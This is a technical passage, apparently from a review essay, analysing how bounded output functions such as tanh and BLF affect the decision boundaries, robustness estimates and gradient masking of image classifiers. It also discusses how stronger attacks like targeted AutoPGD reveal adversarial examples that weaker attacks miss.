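Because BLF falls after its peak, a class with a larger pre-logit can end up with a smaller logit. If two classes have pre-logits of 2.4 and 6, their BLF values are about 1.20 and 1.02, so the classifier chooses the class with 2.4. A pre-logit of 6 gives the same logit as one of about 1.34. With tanh, the classifier would choose the class with 6, although its logit would be only 0.016 larger.

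A classifier with BLF also differs from an ordinary one in that multiplying all the pre-logits by the same positive number can change the predicted class. The cat photograph's scores of 2, 1 and −1 give BLF values of 1.18, 0.86 and −0.86, so the prediction is cat. If all three pre-logits were multiplied by 10, a network without a bounded function would still predict cat, and tanh would keep cat barely ahead. With BLF, cat's 20 maps to about 1.0000001 and dog's 10 to about 1.0008, so the prediction becomes dog.

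This gives BLF an effect that tanh cannot have. A network with BLF cannot reduce its loss indefinitely by scaling up its pre-logits, and the function can move the decision boundary even when the weights stay the same. The new boundary is not necessarily better. For example, an attacker could make a network misclassify an input by raising the true class's pre-logit too far, if another class's pre-logit was close to the peak. Because any pre-logit above 1.28 gives a BLF value greater than 1, the true class's logit can fall by at most 0.20γ this way. The true class therefore remains well ahead of classes with negative pre-logits.

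### Logit size and robustness on CIFAR-10

Kanai and colleagues tested the connection between small logits and robustness by attacking ResNet-18 networks with logits of different sizes on CIFAR-10. They used 100 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit. Robust accuracy was close to zero once the norm of the logit vector exceeded about seven.

The attack defeated networks with tanh despite their small logits, an exception to the idea that small logits bring robustness. Kanai and colleagues attribute this to large pre-logits, as Theorem 2 would predict. BLF kept both the logits and the pre-logits small, and without adversarial training its robust accuracy was comparable to that of methods that penalise large logits.

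These results are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that small logits are enough. They are weaker evidence that small pre-logits are also needed, because BLF differs from tanh in other ways too. It can reorder classes and allows higher maximum confidence at the same γ. Training a tanh network with a penalty on large pre-logits would test their role more directly, because the bounded function would stay the same.

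The threshold of seven is also specific to these networks and this attack, and Lyu and Li's MNIST results show that networks with large logits aren't always fragile. PGD may overestimate the robustness of BLF in particular, because the gradient it follows is multiplied by BLF's slope, which is zero exactly where training pushes the pre-logits.

### A learned scale, and other functions

Choosing γ by hand adds a setting to tune, so an obvious alternative is to train it along with the weights. Kanai and colleagues tried this and it failed to provide a defence. The derivative of the loss shows a likely reason:

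∂L/∂γ = Σₖ pₖ g(zₖ) − g(zₜ)

The sum is an average of the g values, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If the true class has the largest value, the average must be smaller than that value, so the derivative is negative. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising γ once the network classifies the training images correctly. As γ rises, the maximum confidence moves towards 1 and the loss can approach zero again. The scale thus allows the growth that the bounded function was meant to stop.

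Researchers working on other problems observed this growth directly. Hoffer and colleagues found that their learned scale increased logarithmically during training, even with weight decay. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* also reports that a learned scale became large, which loosened the constraint on the network, and that fixing the scale at a lower value improved face recognition.

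Kanai and colleagues also considered two other functions with turning points at finite inputs, a sine and a function they call a "single wave". The sine first peaks at z = π/2, or about 1.57, where its value is 1, so it limits confidence to the same maximum as tanh. Its slope is zero there, and the optimal pre-logits can be finite. But the sine has infinitely many peaks. If a true pre-logit passes the next trough, at 4.71, it moves towards another peak at 7.85, where the loss is as low as at the first. The sine therefore allows small pre-logits but does not favour them over large ones. An overshoot also raises the loss more than with BLF, because the logit can fall from γ to −γ. The single wave has only one peak and one trough, which removes the repeated optima.

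A function that becomes completely flat can give the pre-logits a finite optimum even if it never turns downwards. Clipping each logit at fixed values −λ and λ does this. Once the true pre-logit reaches λ and the others reach −λ, the loss is at its minimum and training pushes them no further. However, training also doesn't pull back a pre-logit that has overshot, so a wrong class above λ receives no correction from that image. Two classes above λ also tie, even if their pre-logits are far apart. Wei and colleagues compared this clipping with their method of shrinking the whole logit vector, which preserves the order of the classes. Both helped with wrong labels, but clipping worked less well, and they identify the lost gradients and changed predictions as its weaknesses.

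## What a bounded output does to the decision boundary near an input

A bounded function can affect the decision boundary by changing which class scores highest for given pre-logits, or by leading training to different weights. Algebra is enough to work out the first effect, but the second requires measurements on trained networks. These measurements are easy to misread because a bounded function shrinks logits, gradients and losses even when the boundary doesn't move.

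### Adding the function to a fixed network

Take a network with fixed weights and pass every pre-logit through the same strictly increasing function g, such as tanh or the sigmoid. A larger input to such a function always gives a larger output. For any image and any two classes j and k, there are three cases:

- if zⱼ > zₖ, then γg(zⱼ) > γg(zₖ)
- if zⱼ = zₖ, then γg(zⱼ) = γg(zₖ)
- if zⱼ < zₖ, then γg(zⱼ) < γg(zₖ)

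The classes therefore have the same order before and after g is applied, and the top two tie at exactly the same images. Those images make up the decision boundary, so the boundary does not move, and every image stays the same distance from it in any norm.

The proof requires the same function for every class. If the tanh output were multiplied by 1 for cat and 3 for dog, the cat photograph's pre-logits of 2 and 1 would become 0.96 and 2.28, and the classifier would choose dog. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, tanh rounds to 1 for any pre-logit above about 9, so two different large pre-logits can produce tied logits.

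Unlike a strictly increasing function, BLF can reorder the classes, because it falls after its peak at a pre-logit of 2.40. Equal pre-logits still give equal logits, so every old tie between two classes remains. New ties appear where two pre-logits on opposite sides of the peak give the same logit, as 1.34 and 6 do. In a two-class network with fixed weights, BLF can therefore add stretches of boundary but cannot remove any, so it never moves the boundary farther from an image. With more classes, a third class may overtake two that used to tie for first place, so the boundary can move closer to an image or farther from it.

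Kanai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with BLF on CIFAR-10, then replaced BLF with tanh without retraining. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 94.58% for the network with standard training and rose from 82.42% to 83.38% for the adversarially trained one. Tanh preserves the order of the pre-logits, so removing the bounded function entirely would give the same accuracies as tanh. BLF therefore changed the predicted class for at least 0.96% of test images in the adversarially trained network and made no net difference to accuracy in the standard one. Any large gain in robustness would probably have to come from the weights.

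### A first-order estimate of the distance

Computing the exact distance from an image to the boundary is impractical for a deep network. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, estimate it by treating the logits as linear functions of the pixels near the image. Let uₖ be the logit of class k, which equals the pre-logit zₖ if there is no bounded function. A small perturbation δ changes it to approximately

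uₖ(x + δ) ≈ uₖ(x) + δ · ∇uₖ(x)

Subtracting a rival's logit from the true class's gives the new logit gap:

uₜ(x + δ) − uₖ(x + δ) ≈ uₜ − uₖ + δ · (∇uₜ − ∇uₖ)

Suppose each pixel value may change by at most ε. The attacker closes the gap fastest by moving every value by ε against the sign of the matching component of ∇uₜ − ∇uₖ. Each component then lowers the gap by ε times its absolute value. Together they lower it by ε‖∇uₜ − ∇uₖ‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The gap reaches zero when ε equals

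ε\* = (uₜ − uₖ) / ‖∇uₜ − ∇uₖ‖₁

This is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. The estimated distance for an image is the smallest ε\* over all rival classes.

The nearest rival class is not always the one with the second-highest score. The cat photograph has a logit gap of 1 for dog and 3 for ship. If the gradient gaps were 20 and 100, the ratios of logit gap to gradient gap would give estimated distances of 0.05 and 0.03, and ship would be the easier target. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, proved that the Euclidean version of this ratio identifies the closest class exactly for linear classifiers. They used it to choose targets for AutoPGD on robust networks. Their attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and usually a few more, and ran about five times faster on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of the extra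 successes targeted a class ranked 52nd by logit.

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant c multiplies both the logit gap and the gradient gap by c, so the estimate ε\* does not change. This is correct for a distance to the boundary, since rescaling doesn't move the boundary. However, ε\* uses only the slopes at the image itself, so it isn't a guaranteed lower bound on that distance, unlike a radius based on the Lipschitz constant.

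### How tanh distorts the estimate

Suppose the true class has a pre-logit of 4 and the only other class has −4, with a gradient gap of 400. Without a bounded function, the logit gap is 8 and the estimated distance to the decision boundary is 8/400 = 0.02. With tanh and γ = 1, the logits become 0.9993 and −0.9993, and the gap falls to about 2.0. By the chain rule, each gradient is multiplied by the slope of tanh, which is about 0.0013 at both 4 and −4. The gradient gap therefore falls from 400 to about 0.54, and the estimated distance rises to 3.7.

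The new estimate is 186 times the old one, although the boundary has not moved. It is also impossible, because pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Choosing another γ doesn't help, since γ cancels in the ratio.

For two opposite pre-logits with a gap of m, tanh multiplies the estimate by sinh(m)/m, where sinh(m) = (eᵐ − e⁻ᵐ)/2:

| Pre-logits | Gap before tanh | Gap after tanh | Slope of tanh | Increase in estimated distance |
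|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.786 | 1.2-fold |
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 1.52 | 0.420 | 1.8-fold |
| 2 and −2 | 4 | 1.93 | 0.071 | 6.8-fold |
| 4 and −4 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.0013 | 186-fold |

The error shrinks to zero as the image approaches the boundary and grows almost exponentially with the pre-logit gap, so it is largest for the images the network classifies most confidently.

BLF is a more extreme case because its slope is zero at the optimal pre-logits. A network that reached them would have a gradient gap of zero for every training image, so its estimated distance to the decision boundary would be infinite, wherever the boundary actually was.

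The error can also go the other way. Suppose the pre-logits are 4 and 0, and their gradients each have an L1 norm of 100 but point in nearly the same direction, so the gradient gap is only 10. The estimate is 4/10 = 0.4. Tanh almost eliminates the first gradient and leaves the second unchanged, so they no longer cancel. The gradient gap rises to about 100 while the logit gap falls to 1.0, and the estimate drops to 0.01.

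Calculating the ratio from the pre-logits fixes the problem for tanh, since they have the same decision boundary. Doing the same for BLF avoids its zero slope but misses any boundary that BLF adds.

A large logit gap and a low loss at an image do not determine how the network behaves nearby. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) proved that for any logit gap, however large, and any loss, however small, some classifier has a larger gap and a smaller loss at a point while its logits change arbitrarily fast around that point.

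### Predicted and measured accuracy

Shafahi and colleagues tested the formula on networks without a bounded function. They counted an image as robust if its estimated distance exceeded the perturbation limit, then compared the resulting accuracy with what attacks left:

| Network | Limit | Predicted | Attack on cross-entropy | Attack on margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 0.3 | 0.0% | 7.05% | 0.23% |
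| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 56.73% | 95.25% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 8/255 | 0.0% | 13.33% | 10.64% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 54.97% | 56.22% | 55.57% |

The close match in the last row is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because the measured values are identical to those reported for FGSM, which takes a single step and so relies on the same linear approximation. Against 20 steps of PGD, the same network's accuracy was only 45.84% with cross-entropy and 46.90% with the margin loss, so the formula overestimated it by about eight or nine points.

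They call the formula a good ballpark approximation on MNIST, but its estimate for the adversarially trained network is almost 39 points too low. The limit of 0.3 is nearly ten times that for CIFAR-10, so the logits can depart further from a straight line. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that a black pixel can't get darker or a white one lighter. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so an attacker can't make many of the changes that the formula assumes. The two rows for standard training are of little use for judging the formula's precision, because almost every image fails either way.

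Other work supports the linear approximation at small distances. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that this approximation was a good predictor of the perturbation size at which the top two logits cross. Melamed and colleagues found that the logits of robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet stayed close to their linear approximations on the way from an image to an adversarial example. The gradients changed very little in random directions but noticeably more in adversarial ones, where small deviations added up.

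Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, located the boundary directly around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Adversarial training moved it farther from the images and made it flatter, and the type of training mattered more than the architecture or the test accuracy. A flatter boundary may help explain why a linear formula works reasonably well for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. But a flat boundary isn't enough to make the formula accurate. A linear classifier followed by tanh has a perfectly flat boundary between any two classes, and the formula's estimate can still be 186 times too large.

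### How adversarial training changes the two gaps

In the formula, the distance grows if the logit gap grows, the gradients shrink, or the gradients point in more similar directions and so cancel. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training shrank the logit gaps on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it shrank the gradient gaps much more, so the estimated distances grew. On MNIST the gradients also became slightly more similar in direction. The logit gaps shrank because a network makes more mistakes on perturbed images and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so lower confidence reduces the loss.

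This finding is the main empirical reason to expect that limiting the logits will help. If the logit gap and the gradient gap are linked, shrinking the logits directly might shrink the gradients too. Shafahi and colleagues later tested this idea with logit squeezing and label smoothing. In adversarial training, however, the benefit comes from the smaller gradient gap, and a smaller logit gap on its own reduces the distance to the decision boundary.

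In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) confirmed that adversarial training lowers both the largest logit and the logit gap. They also found two pieces of evidence against small logits being the cause of robustness. Within an adversarially trained network, images with larger logit gaps were more robust. Late in training, the largest logits on the training images became much bigger while the network stayed highly robust.

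Seguin and colleagues then trained a second network on clean images to copy the logits of an adversarially trained one, and it gained some of that network's robustness. When they shuffled the logits of the lower-ranked classes before copying, the set of values for each image stayed the same, but the second network could lose some or all of that robustness. The robustness depended on which wrong classes received which scores, and a bounded function doesn't supply that information. They consider it unlikely that simple limits on the logits can make a network robust.

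The logit gap is more useful for comparing images within one network. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) used an attack to estimate the distance from each test image to the boundary in 32 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then checked whether the logit gap put the images in the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was at least 0.68 in 30 networks but only 0.28 and 0.43 in the other two. The correlation did not depend on robust accuracy, and the network with 0.43 was among the most robust on CIFAR-10. A large gap can therefore identify images farther from the boundary in most of these networks, but it can't show which of two networks is more robust.

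### Smaller layer norms in trained networks

Training with a bounded function helps only if the slopes of the pre-logits shrink by more than the gaps. Kanai and colleagues looked for smaller slopes in the convolution layers of ResNet-18. They measured each layer's L-infinity operator norm, which is the most that the layer can multiply the largest change in its input values. The averages over the layers were:

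| Training | No bounded function | BLF | BLF with learned scale | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.6 | 11.2 | 20.1 | – |
| Adversarial | 17.1 | 4.4 | 16.8 | 13.3 |

BLF reduced the average by 43% in standard training and by 74% in adversarial training, but a learned scale removed almost all of the effect. Kanai and colleagues conclude that BLF leads to small Lipschitz constants. The table does show that BLF changed the weights, which could not be established by algebra alone.

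The average of the layers' norms is weaker evidence about the slope of the whole network. The Lipschitz constant of a simple chain of layers is at most the product of their norms, which the average does not determine. Two layers with norms of 10 and 10 have a product of 100, while norms of 1 and 19 have the same average but a product of 19. ResNet-18 also normally follows each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs to a standard spread, so halving a convolution's weights halves its norm but leaves the network's predictions practically unchanged.

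The norms don't follow robustness closely either. BLF with standard training had a lower average norm (11.2) than plain adversarial training (17.1), but a targeted attack reduced its accuracy to zero, while plain adversarial training kept 46.1%.

### Why a flatter loss does not mean a more distant boundary

Kanai and colleagues also measured how much random noise changed the loss. They added two random patterns of +1s and −1s to each of eight CIFAR-10 training images, multiplying each pattern by a strength between −16/255 and 16/255. For each image, they recorded the difference between the highest and lowest cross-entropy over all combinations of strengths. After standard training, the average difference was 9.38 without a bounded function and 1.28 with BLF. They interpret the smaller change as greater robustness to random noise, and attribute it to a small Lipschitz constant.

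But BLF's limits on the loss rule out a change as large as 9.38. For ten classes, the table below takes an image that the network classifies as confidently as it can, and gives the increase in loss at three points:

| Scale γ | Smallest increase at which another class can tie | Increase beyond which the prediction must be wrong | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
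| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 2.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.41 | 1.71 | 4.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.49 | 1.89 | 4.67 |
| No bounded function | 0.69 | 2.30 | No limit |

The second column assumes that one wrong class's logit rises to equal the true class's while the other wrong classes' logits stay at their minimum. The third follows because the most probable of ten classes always has a probability of at least 0.1, so a loss above ln 10 means the model has misclassified the input.

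The scales in the table are among those that Kanai and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. Even at the largest, 1.2, the loss could rise by at most 4.67. Since the undefended network's loss changed by 9.38 on average, noise must have made it misclassify at least one of the eight images. But most of such a change happens after the image has crossed the boundary, as the network becomes more confident in its mistake. With BLF and γ = 1, an increase of 1.28 could leave the image correctly classified or take it well past the boundary, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

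Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack. If the gradient of the logit gap has the same magnitude for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, the worst perturbation shifts every value in the direction that lowers the gap, and all 3,072 effects add up. With random signs, the effects mostly cancel, and their total is typically only about √3,072, or 55, times a single effect. In the linear approximation, one noise pattern at 16/255 therefore shifts the gap about as much as a worst-case perturbation of 0.3/255. A network can tolerate such noise and still have a decision boundary well within 8/255 of the input.

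In adversarially trained models, BLF reduced the average change in loss 40-fold, from 0.269 to 0.0068, but barely changed accuracy under the targeted attack, which was 46.2% with BLF and 46.1% without it. TRADES reduced the change in loss only slightly, to 0.263, but its accuracy under the same attack was 49.9%.

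## Does a bounded output remove adversarial examples or hide them?

Robust accuracy counts every failed attack as a success for the defence, even if an adversarial example exists and the attack didn't find it. Bounded output functions make such misses more likely because their flat slopes, which inflate distance estimates, also weaken the gradients that an attack follows. A network with tanh or BLF can therefore do well against a standard attack even if its decision boundary hasn't moved.

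### How saturation stops an attack

A bounded function is saturated where it is nearly flat, as tanh is for large positive or negative inputs. With such a function g before softmax, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as

∇ₓL = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) · γ g′(zₖ) · ∇ₓzₖ

The first factor in each term is the predicted probability minus the target, the second is the slope of the bounded function times the scale, and the third describes how the pixels affect the pre-logit. In an ordinary network that is very confident in the right class, the first factor is close to zero for every class. With tanh, ten classes and γ = 1, the first factor for the true class is never closer to zero than −0.55, but the slope can become extremely small. At a pre-logit of 10, it is about 0.000000008.

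PGD with an L-infinity limit uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny slope wouldn't weaken the attack if the computer preserved it. But in 32-bit arithmetic, tanh(10) rounds to 1, and software that computes the slope as 1 − tanh² gets exactly zero. If this happens for every class, the whole gradient is zero and no step changes the image. If it happens only for the true class, the attack still changes the image, but only to raise the other classes' outputs.

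Changing the loss doesn't solve the problem. The margin loss contains no probabilities, but its gradient for the strongest rival k is γ[g′(zₖ)∇ₓzₖ − g′(zₜ)∇ₓzₜ], which still includes the slopes g′(zₖ) and g′(zₜ). The DLR loss is a ratio of differences between the same logits, so every term of its gradient also contains a slope.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, measured the effect in small networks, using a proposed defence that saturates sigmoid hidden units through a training penalty pushing them towards 0 or 1. The saturated network kept 96.6% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 2.5% without the penalty. But for 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM added no perturbation. They then made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient, and tested the resulting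 images on the unmodified saturated network. A single FGSM step was now enough to reduce its accuracy to 1.7%, which showed that the adversarial examples were still there.

### Testing the pre-logits

Tanh and the sigmoid preserve the order of the classes, so an attacker can easily avoid their slopes by removing the function and finding an image that fools the remaining network. The full network will make the same mistake on that image, apart from rare ties caused by rounding. The gradient of the margin loss on the pre-logits is ∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓzₜ, which does not include the slope of g.

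If an attack leaves 80% robust accuracy when it targets the logits and 5% when it targets the pre-logits, 5% is the better estimate of the network's robustness, with or without the bounded output function. A white-box attacker knows the weights and can always target the pre-logits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of evaluation guidelines, similarly recommends testing any defence that adds layers to a baseline network by attacking the baseline and then trying the resulting images on the defended version. Some of those images usually fail to transfer, but they all should if the added layer is an increasing output function.

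The choice of loss still matters, because large pre-logits can saturate softmax itself. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes this in networks trained on voting data, which often gave one of their two classes a probability of exactly 1. Rounding then produced zero gradients in two of the architectures. On a third, AutoPGD did not become steadily more effective as the perturbation limit grew. This was a sign that the attack was malfunctioning, because a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. A test on pre-logits should therefore use the margin loss or DLR, or first divide the pre-logits by a constant, as Croce and Hein did with the logits of a published model.

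### Tanh and sigmoid outputs trained at high temperature

In *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022) deliberately tried to produce zero gradients. They divided the pre-logits z by a temperature T and applied tanh or a sigmoid s before softmax, so each logit was tanh(z/T) or s(z/T). They trained with T = 50 on CIFAR-10 and T = 20 on MNIST, then removed the temperature for testing.

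Suppose training at T = 50 brings the true class's tanh output to 0.9. This requires z/50 = 1.47, so the pre-logit z is about 74. Without the temperature, the output becomes tanh(74), where the slope of tanh is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴. Tuna and colleagues recommend high numerical precision to avoid rounding errors, but even in 64-bit arithmetic tanh rounds to 1 for any input above about 19. Removing the temperature changes the gradients that an attacker can compute but not the decision boundary, because tanh(z/50) and tanh(z) both increase with z and so rank the classes in the same order.

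Tuna and colleagues wanted to block targeted attacks as well as untargeted ones. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) argues that defensive distillation, an earlier defence that also used a high training temperature, is inherently unable to stop targeted attacks. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class c, and the derivative of that loss with respect to the class's logit is p_c − 1. When the network assigns a probability near 1 to the right class, p_c is near zero and the derivative is near −1, which is large enough for an attack to use. The derivative would vanish only if the network assigned a probability near 1 to the wrong class. Tuna and colleagues make the slope of the output function vanish, which suppresses the gradient whichever class the attacker chooses.

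On CIFAR-10, their undefended convolutional network classified 83.95% of clean images correctly, compared with 82.37% for the sigmoid version and 80.15% for the tanh version. The networks also differed in their dropout rates, so the output function may not account for the whole loss of accuracy. The attacks started only from correctly classified images and succeeded on the following percentages of them:

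| Attack | No function, 3/255 | Sigmoid, 3/255 | tanh, 3/255 | No function, 6/255 | Sigmoid, 6/255 | tanh, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.38 | 4.07 | 1.64 | 80.58 | 4.04 | 1.70 |
| Targeted FGSM | 22.84 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 25.41 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| BIM | 93.53 | 2.61 | 0.95 | 96.75 | 3.07 | 1.14 |
| Targeted BIM | 57.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 68.16 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 2.93 | 1.36 | 100 | 3.08 | 1.75 |
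| DeepFool | 99.98 | 2.22 | 0.87 | 99.98 | 2.17 | 0.89 |

BIM, the basic iterative method, is essentially PGD without a random start, and was run for 20 steps. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function and moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary. For DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, Tuna and colleagues used Euclidean limits of 0.798 and 1.596, which they calculated to match 3/255 and 6/255.

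The six attacks that Tuna and colleagues ran all use gradients. They mention Square Attack and HopSkipJump but ran neither, although they note that Square Attack can break defences that rely on gradient masking, and HopSkipJump needs only the predicted class. They also did not run AutoPGD, SPSA, a transfer attack or any attack on the pre-logits. Their attacker knows the architecture and weights but uses the model "as it is", and so cannot take the simple step of deleting the output function.

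The table shows two of the signs of masking that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. FGSM succeeded more often than BIM on both bounded networks at both limits, although a single-step attack should not beat an iterative one. Doubling the limit barely changed the success rates, although it should have raised them considerably, and two of the sigmoid network's rates fell slightly.

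Tuna and colleagues attribute DeepFool's failure to the extra non-linearity at the output, but gradient masking explains it just as well. DeepFool estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the logit gap by the norm of the gradient difference. A saturated tanh can shrink the gradients so much that the estimate becomes enormous, or that they round to zero and the division fails.

If the figures reflected real robustness, a small tanh network with standard training would keep about 79% accuracy under BIM at 6/255. Removing tanh and attacking the pre-logits with the margin loss would test this directly and take little compute. Cross-entropy would not be enough, because pre-logits of 74 and −74 differ by 148, so the wrong class's probability rounds to zero. Restoring the training temperature would also work, since the slope in the example is then about 0.004. Brendel and Bethge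 recovered usable gradients in a similar way, by making their sigmoids less steep. Without such a test, the experiment shows that the networks have very small gradients, as intended, but provides little evidence about where their boundaries are.

### How BLF misdirects an attack

Training with BLF keeps the pre-logits too small to reach the values at which tanh rounds to 1. BLF's problem is instead its slope, which is zero at the function's peak, at a pre-logit of 2.40, and negative beyond it.

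Suppose the true class has a pre-logit of 3, where BLF is 1.18 and its slope is −0.065. A gradient attack raises the loss by lowering the true class's logit, which on this side of the peak means raising the pre-logit. But BLF never falls below 1 there, so moving in this direction cannot cause a misclassification unless a rival class already has a logit above γ. To bring the true logit down to the level of an ordinary rival, the pre-logit has to fall below 2.40, and the loss first decreases along that path before it rises. Similarly, if a wrong class has a pre-logit of −3, the attack pushes it further down.

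An attack with small steps can get stuck on the wrong side of the peak, while one with larger steps may jump across it. This may be partly why AutoPGD, which starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit, does well against BLF. In their comparison of attacks on published defences, Croce and Hein found that plain PGD beat AutoPGD mainly on models where keeping this extreme step size throughout the attack worked best, which they attribute to gradient masking.

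### Replacing BLF with tanh

Kanai and colleagues tested for masking by replacing BLF with tanh in the trained network when generating attacks. This removes both the flat point and the reversal. The slope of tanh is 0.032 at a pre-logit of 2.40 and 0.0099 at 3. Both values are positive and much too large to round to zero, so an attack that uses the sign of the gradient can follow them.

The network with standard training is as accurate on clean images with tanh as without it, so an attacker could reasonably use the tanh version as a stand-in.

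Surviving the test did not show that an image was safe. Equal accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee equal predictions on perturbed ones, where a pre-logit may lie beyond the peak. A perturbation that fools the tanh version can therefore fail against BLF, and the attack can't correct for this because it never evaluates BLF. Athalye and colleagues had the same problem with other defences. Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real network forwards and substitutes a better-behaved function only when computing the gradient. They found that using the substitute in both directions was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. For BLF, BPDA would calculate the loss with BLF and the slopes with tanh. Replacing BLF with tanh also doesn't fix other causes of attack failure, such as an unsuitable loss or too few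 restarts.

### Stronger attacks on BLF

Kanai and colleagues also ran attacks that don't use the network's gradients, as well as two forms of AutoPGD. For ResNet-18 with BLF and standard training on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, they report:

| Attack | How it searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.58% |
| Square Attack | Random changes, compared by class scores | 31.7% |
| SPSA | Slopes estimated from loss values | 23.4% |
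| AutoPGD with cross-entropy | Gradients, towards any wrong class | 3.8% |
| Targeted AutoPGD | Gradients, towards a chosen wrong class | 0.0% |

The last row shows that practically every test image has an adversarial example within 8/255, including the 31.7% for which Square Attack found none. BLF with standard training had hidden those examples from the weaker attacks rather than removing them.

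The targeted attack that Croce and Hein designed uses a modified DLR loss. For a target class k it maximises

−(uₜ − uₖ) / (u₍₁₎ − (u₍₃₎ + u₍₄₎)/2)

where u₍₁₎, u₍₃₎ and u₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. This loss still contains BLF's slopes, so it doesn't remove the masking described above. Its advantage may come from concentrating on one rival. Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, and an ordinary network can give the leading rival hundreds of times the weight of the others. With BLF and γ = 1, no class can have more than about 11 times the probability of another, and when all the wrong logits are at their minimum the weights are equal. The untargeted attack then tries to raise nine classes at once, and the directions that favour different classes may partly cancel.

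A defence with a different mechanism showed a similar pattern. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a masking procedure, ConjMask, that strongly resisted standard gradient attacks, but accuracy fell almost to zero under AutoPGD with the DLR loss. The paper concludes that resistance along the cross-entropy gradient left another weakness unaddressed.

A result of 0.0% at 8/255 doesn't rule out a small improvement. For example, BLF could have moved the boundary from a typical distance of 1/255 to 3/255, and the attack would still succeed on every image. Running targeted AutoPGD at several smaller limits, on networks with and without BLF, would reveal such a change. The earlier results at 4/255 can't reveal it because they come from ordinary PGD.

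The figures for the individual attacks also come from single runs, so they do not show how much accuracy varies between training runs. Kanai and colleagues did not set aside a validation set. If they used test images to choose the scale or which version of the network to keep, the accuracies under attack could be slightly too high. Neither weakness is likely to affect the conclusion from the targeted attack, but both make small differences between BLF and other methods hard to interpret.

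### What surviving a gradient-free attack proves

Kanai and colleagues infer from the SPSA and Square Attack results that BLF does more than obfuscate gradients. They reason that masking gradients shouldn't help against an attack that doesn't use them, so the remaining accuracy must be due to something else.

This does not follow, because the difficulty comes from the shape of the loss itself, not from errors in computing its gradients. SPSA estimates the slope of that loss from its values, so where the loss is flat or slopes the wrong way, even a perfect estimate would be as misleading as the exact gradient. Square Attack compares the scores directly but has a related problem. If the true class has a pre-logit of 3, a change that raises it to 4 reduces the logit from 1.18γ to 1.105γ, so the attack may keep the change even though it moves the image away from the useful side of the peak. It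 would reject a change that lowered the pre-logit to 2.40, unless a rival's logit rose enough to compensate.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that gradient-free attacks can also be obstructed, particularly those that depend on the model's confidence values. According to the paper, attacks that use only the predicted class are harder to obstruct by accident. Such an attack would be a better check on BLF, although it needs many more queries. The case for using one is even clearer for a fully saturated tanh network, whose scores may not change until the predicted class does.

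Gradient-free attacks are more useful for exposing gradient masking than for ruling it out. If they beat gradient-based attacks, the gradients are probably unreliable. Here, AutoPGD was much stronger than both SPSA and Square Attack, so that warning sign is absent. BLF's gradients evidently contain enough information for a well-designed attack, and the accuracies of 23.4% and 31.7% mainly reflect the weakness of the two gradient-free searches.

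BLF may still have made the network somewhat more robust. The network's layers had smaller norms after standard training, and the accuracy that remained under attack is compatible with a decision boundary that is either slightly farther away or harder to find. The gradient-free results can't distinguish between these explanations, but the targeted result limits how much a more distant boundary could have contributed.

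### Whether untargeted and black-box threats rescue the result

Kanai and colleagues respond to the result on targeted attacks by arguing that untargeted and black-box attacks are still practical threats, so defending against them is useful. One half of this argument is stronger than the other.

An attacker who wants any mistake can run a targeted attack against each wrong class and keep whichever one succeeds. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so 0.0% is also an upper bound on robust accuracy against untargeted attackers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying both kinds of attack, because targeting each class separately sometimes works better than a single untargeted attempt. The untargeted version of AutoPGD left robust accuracy at only 3.8%.

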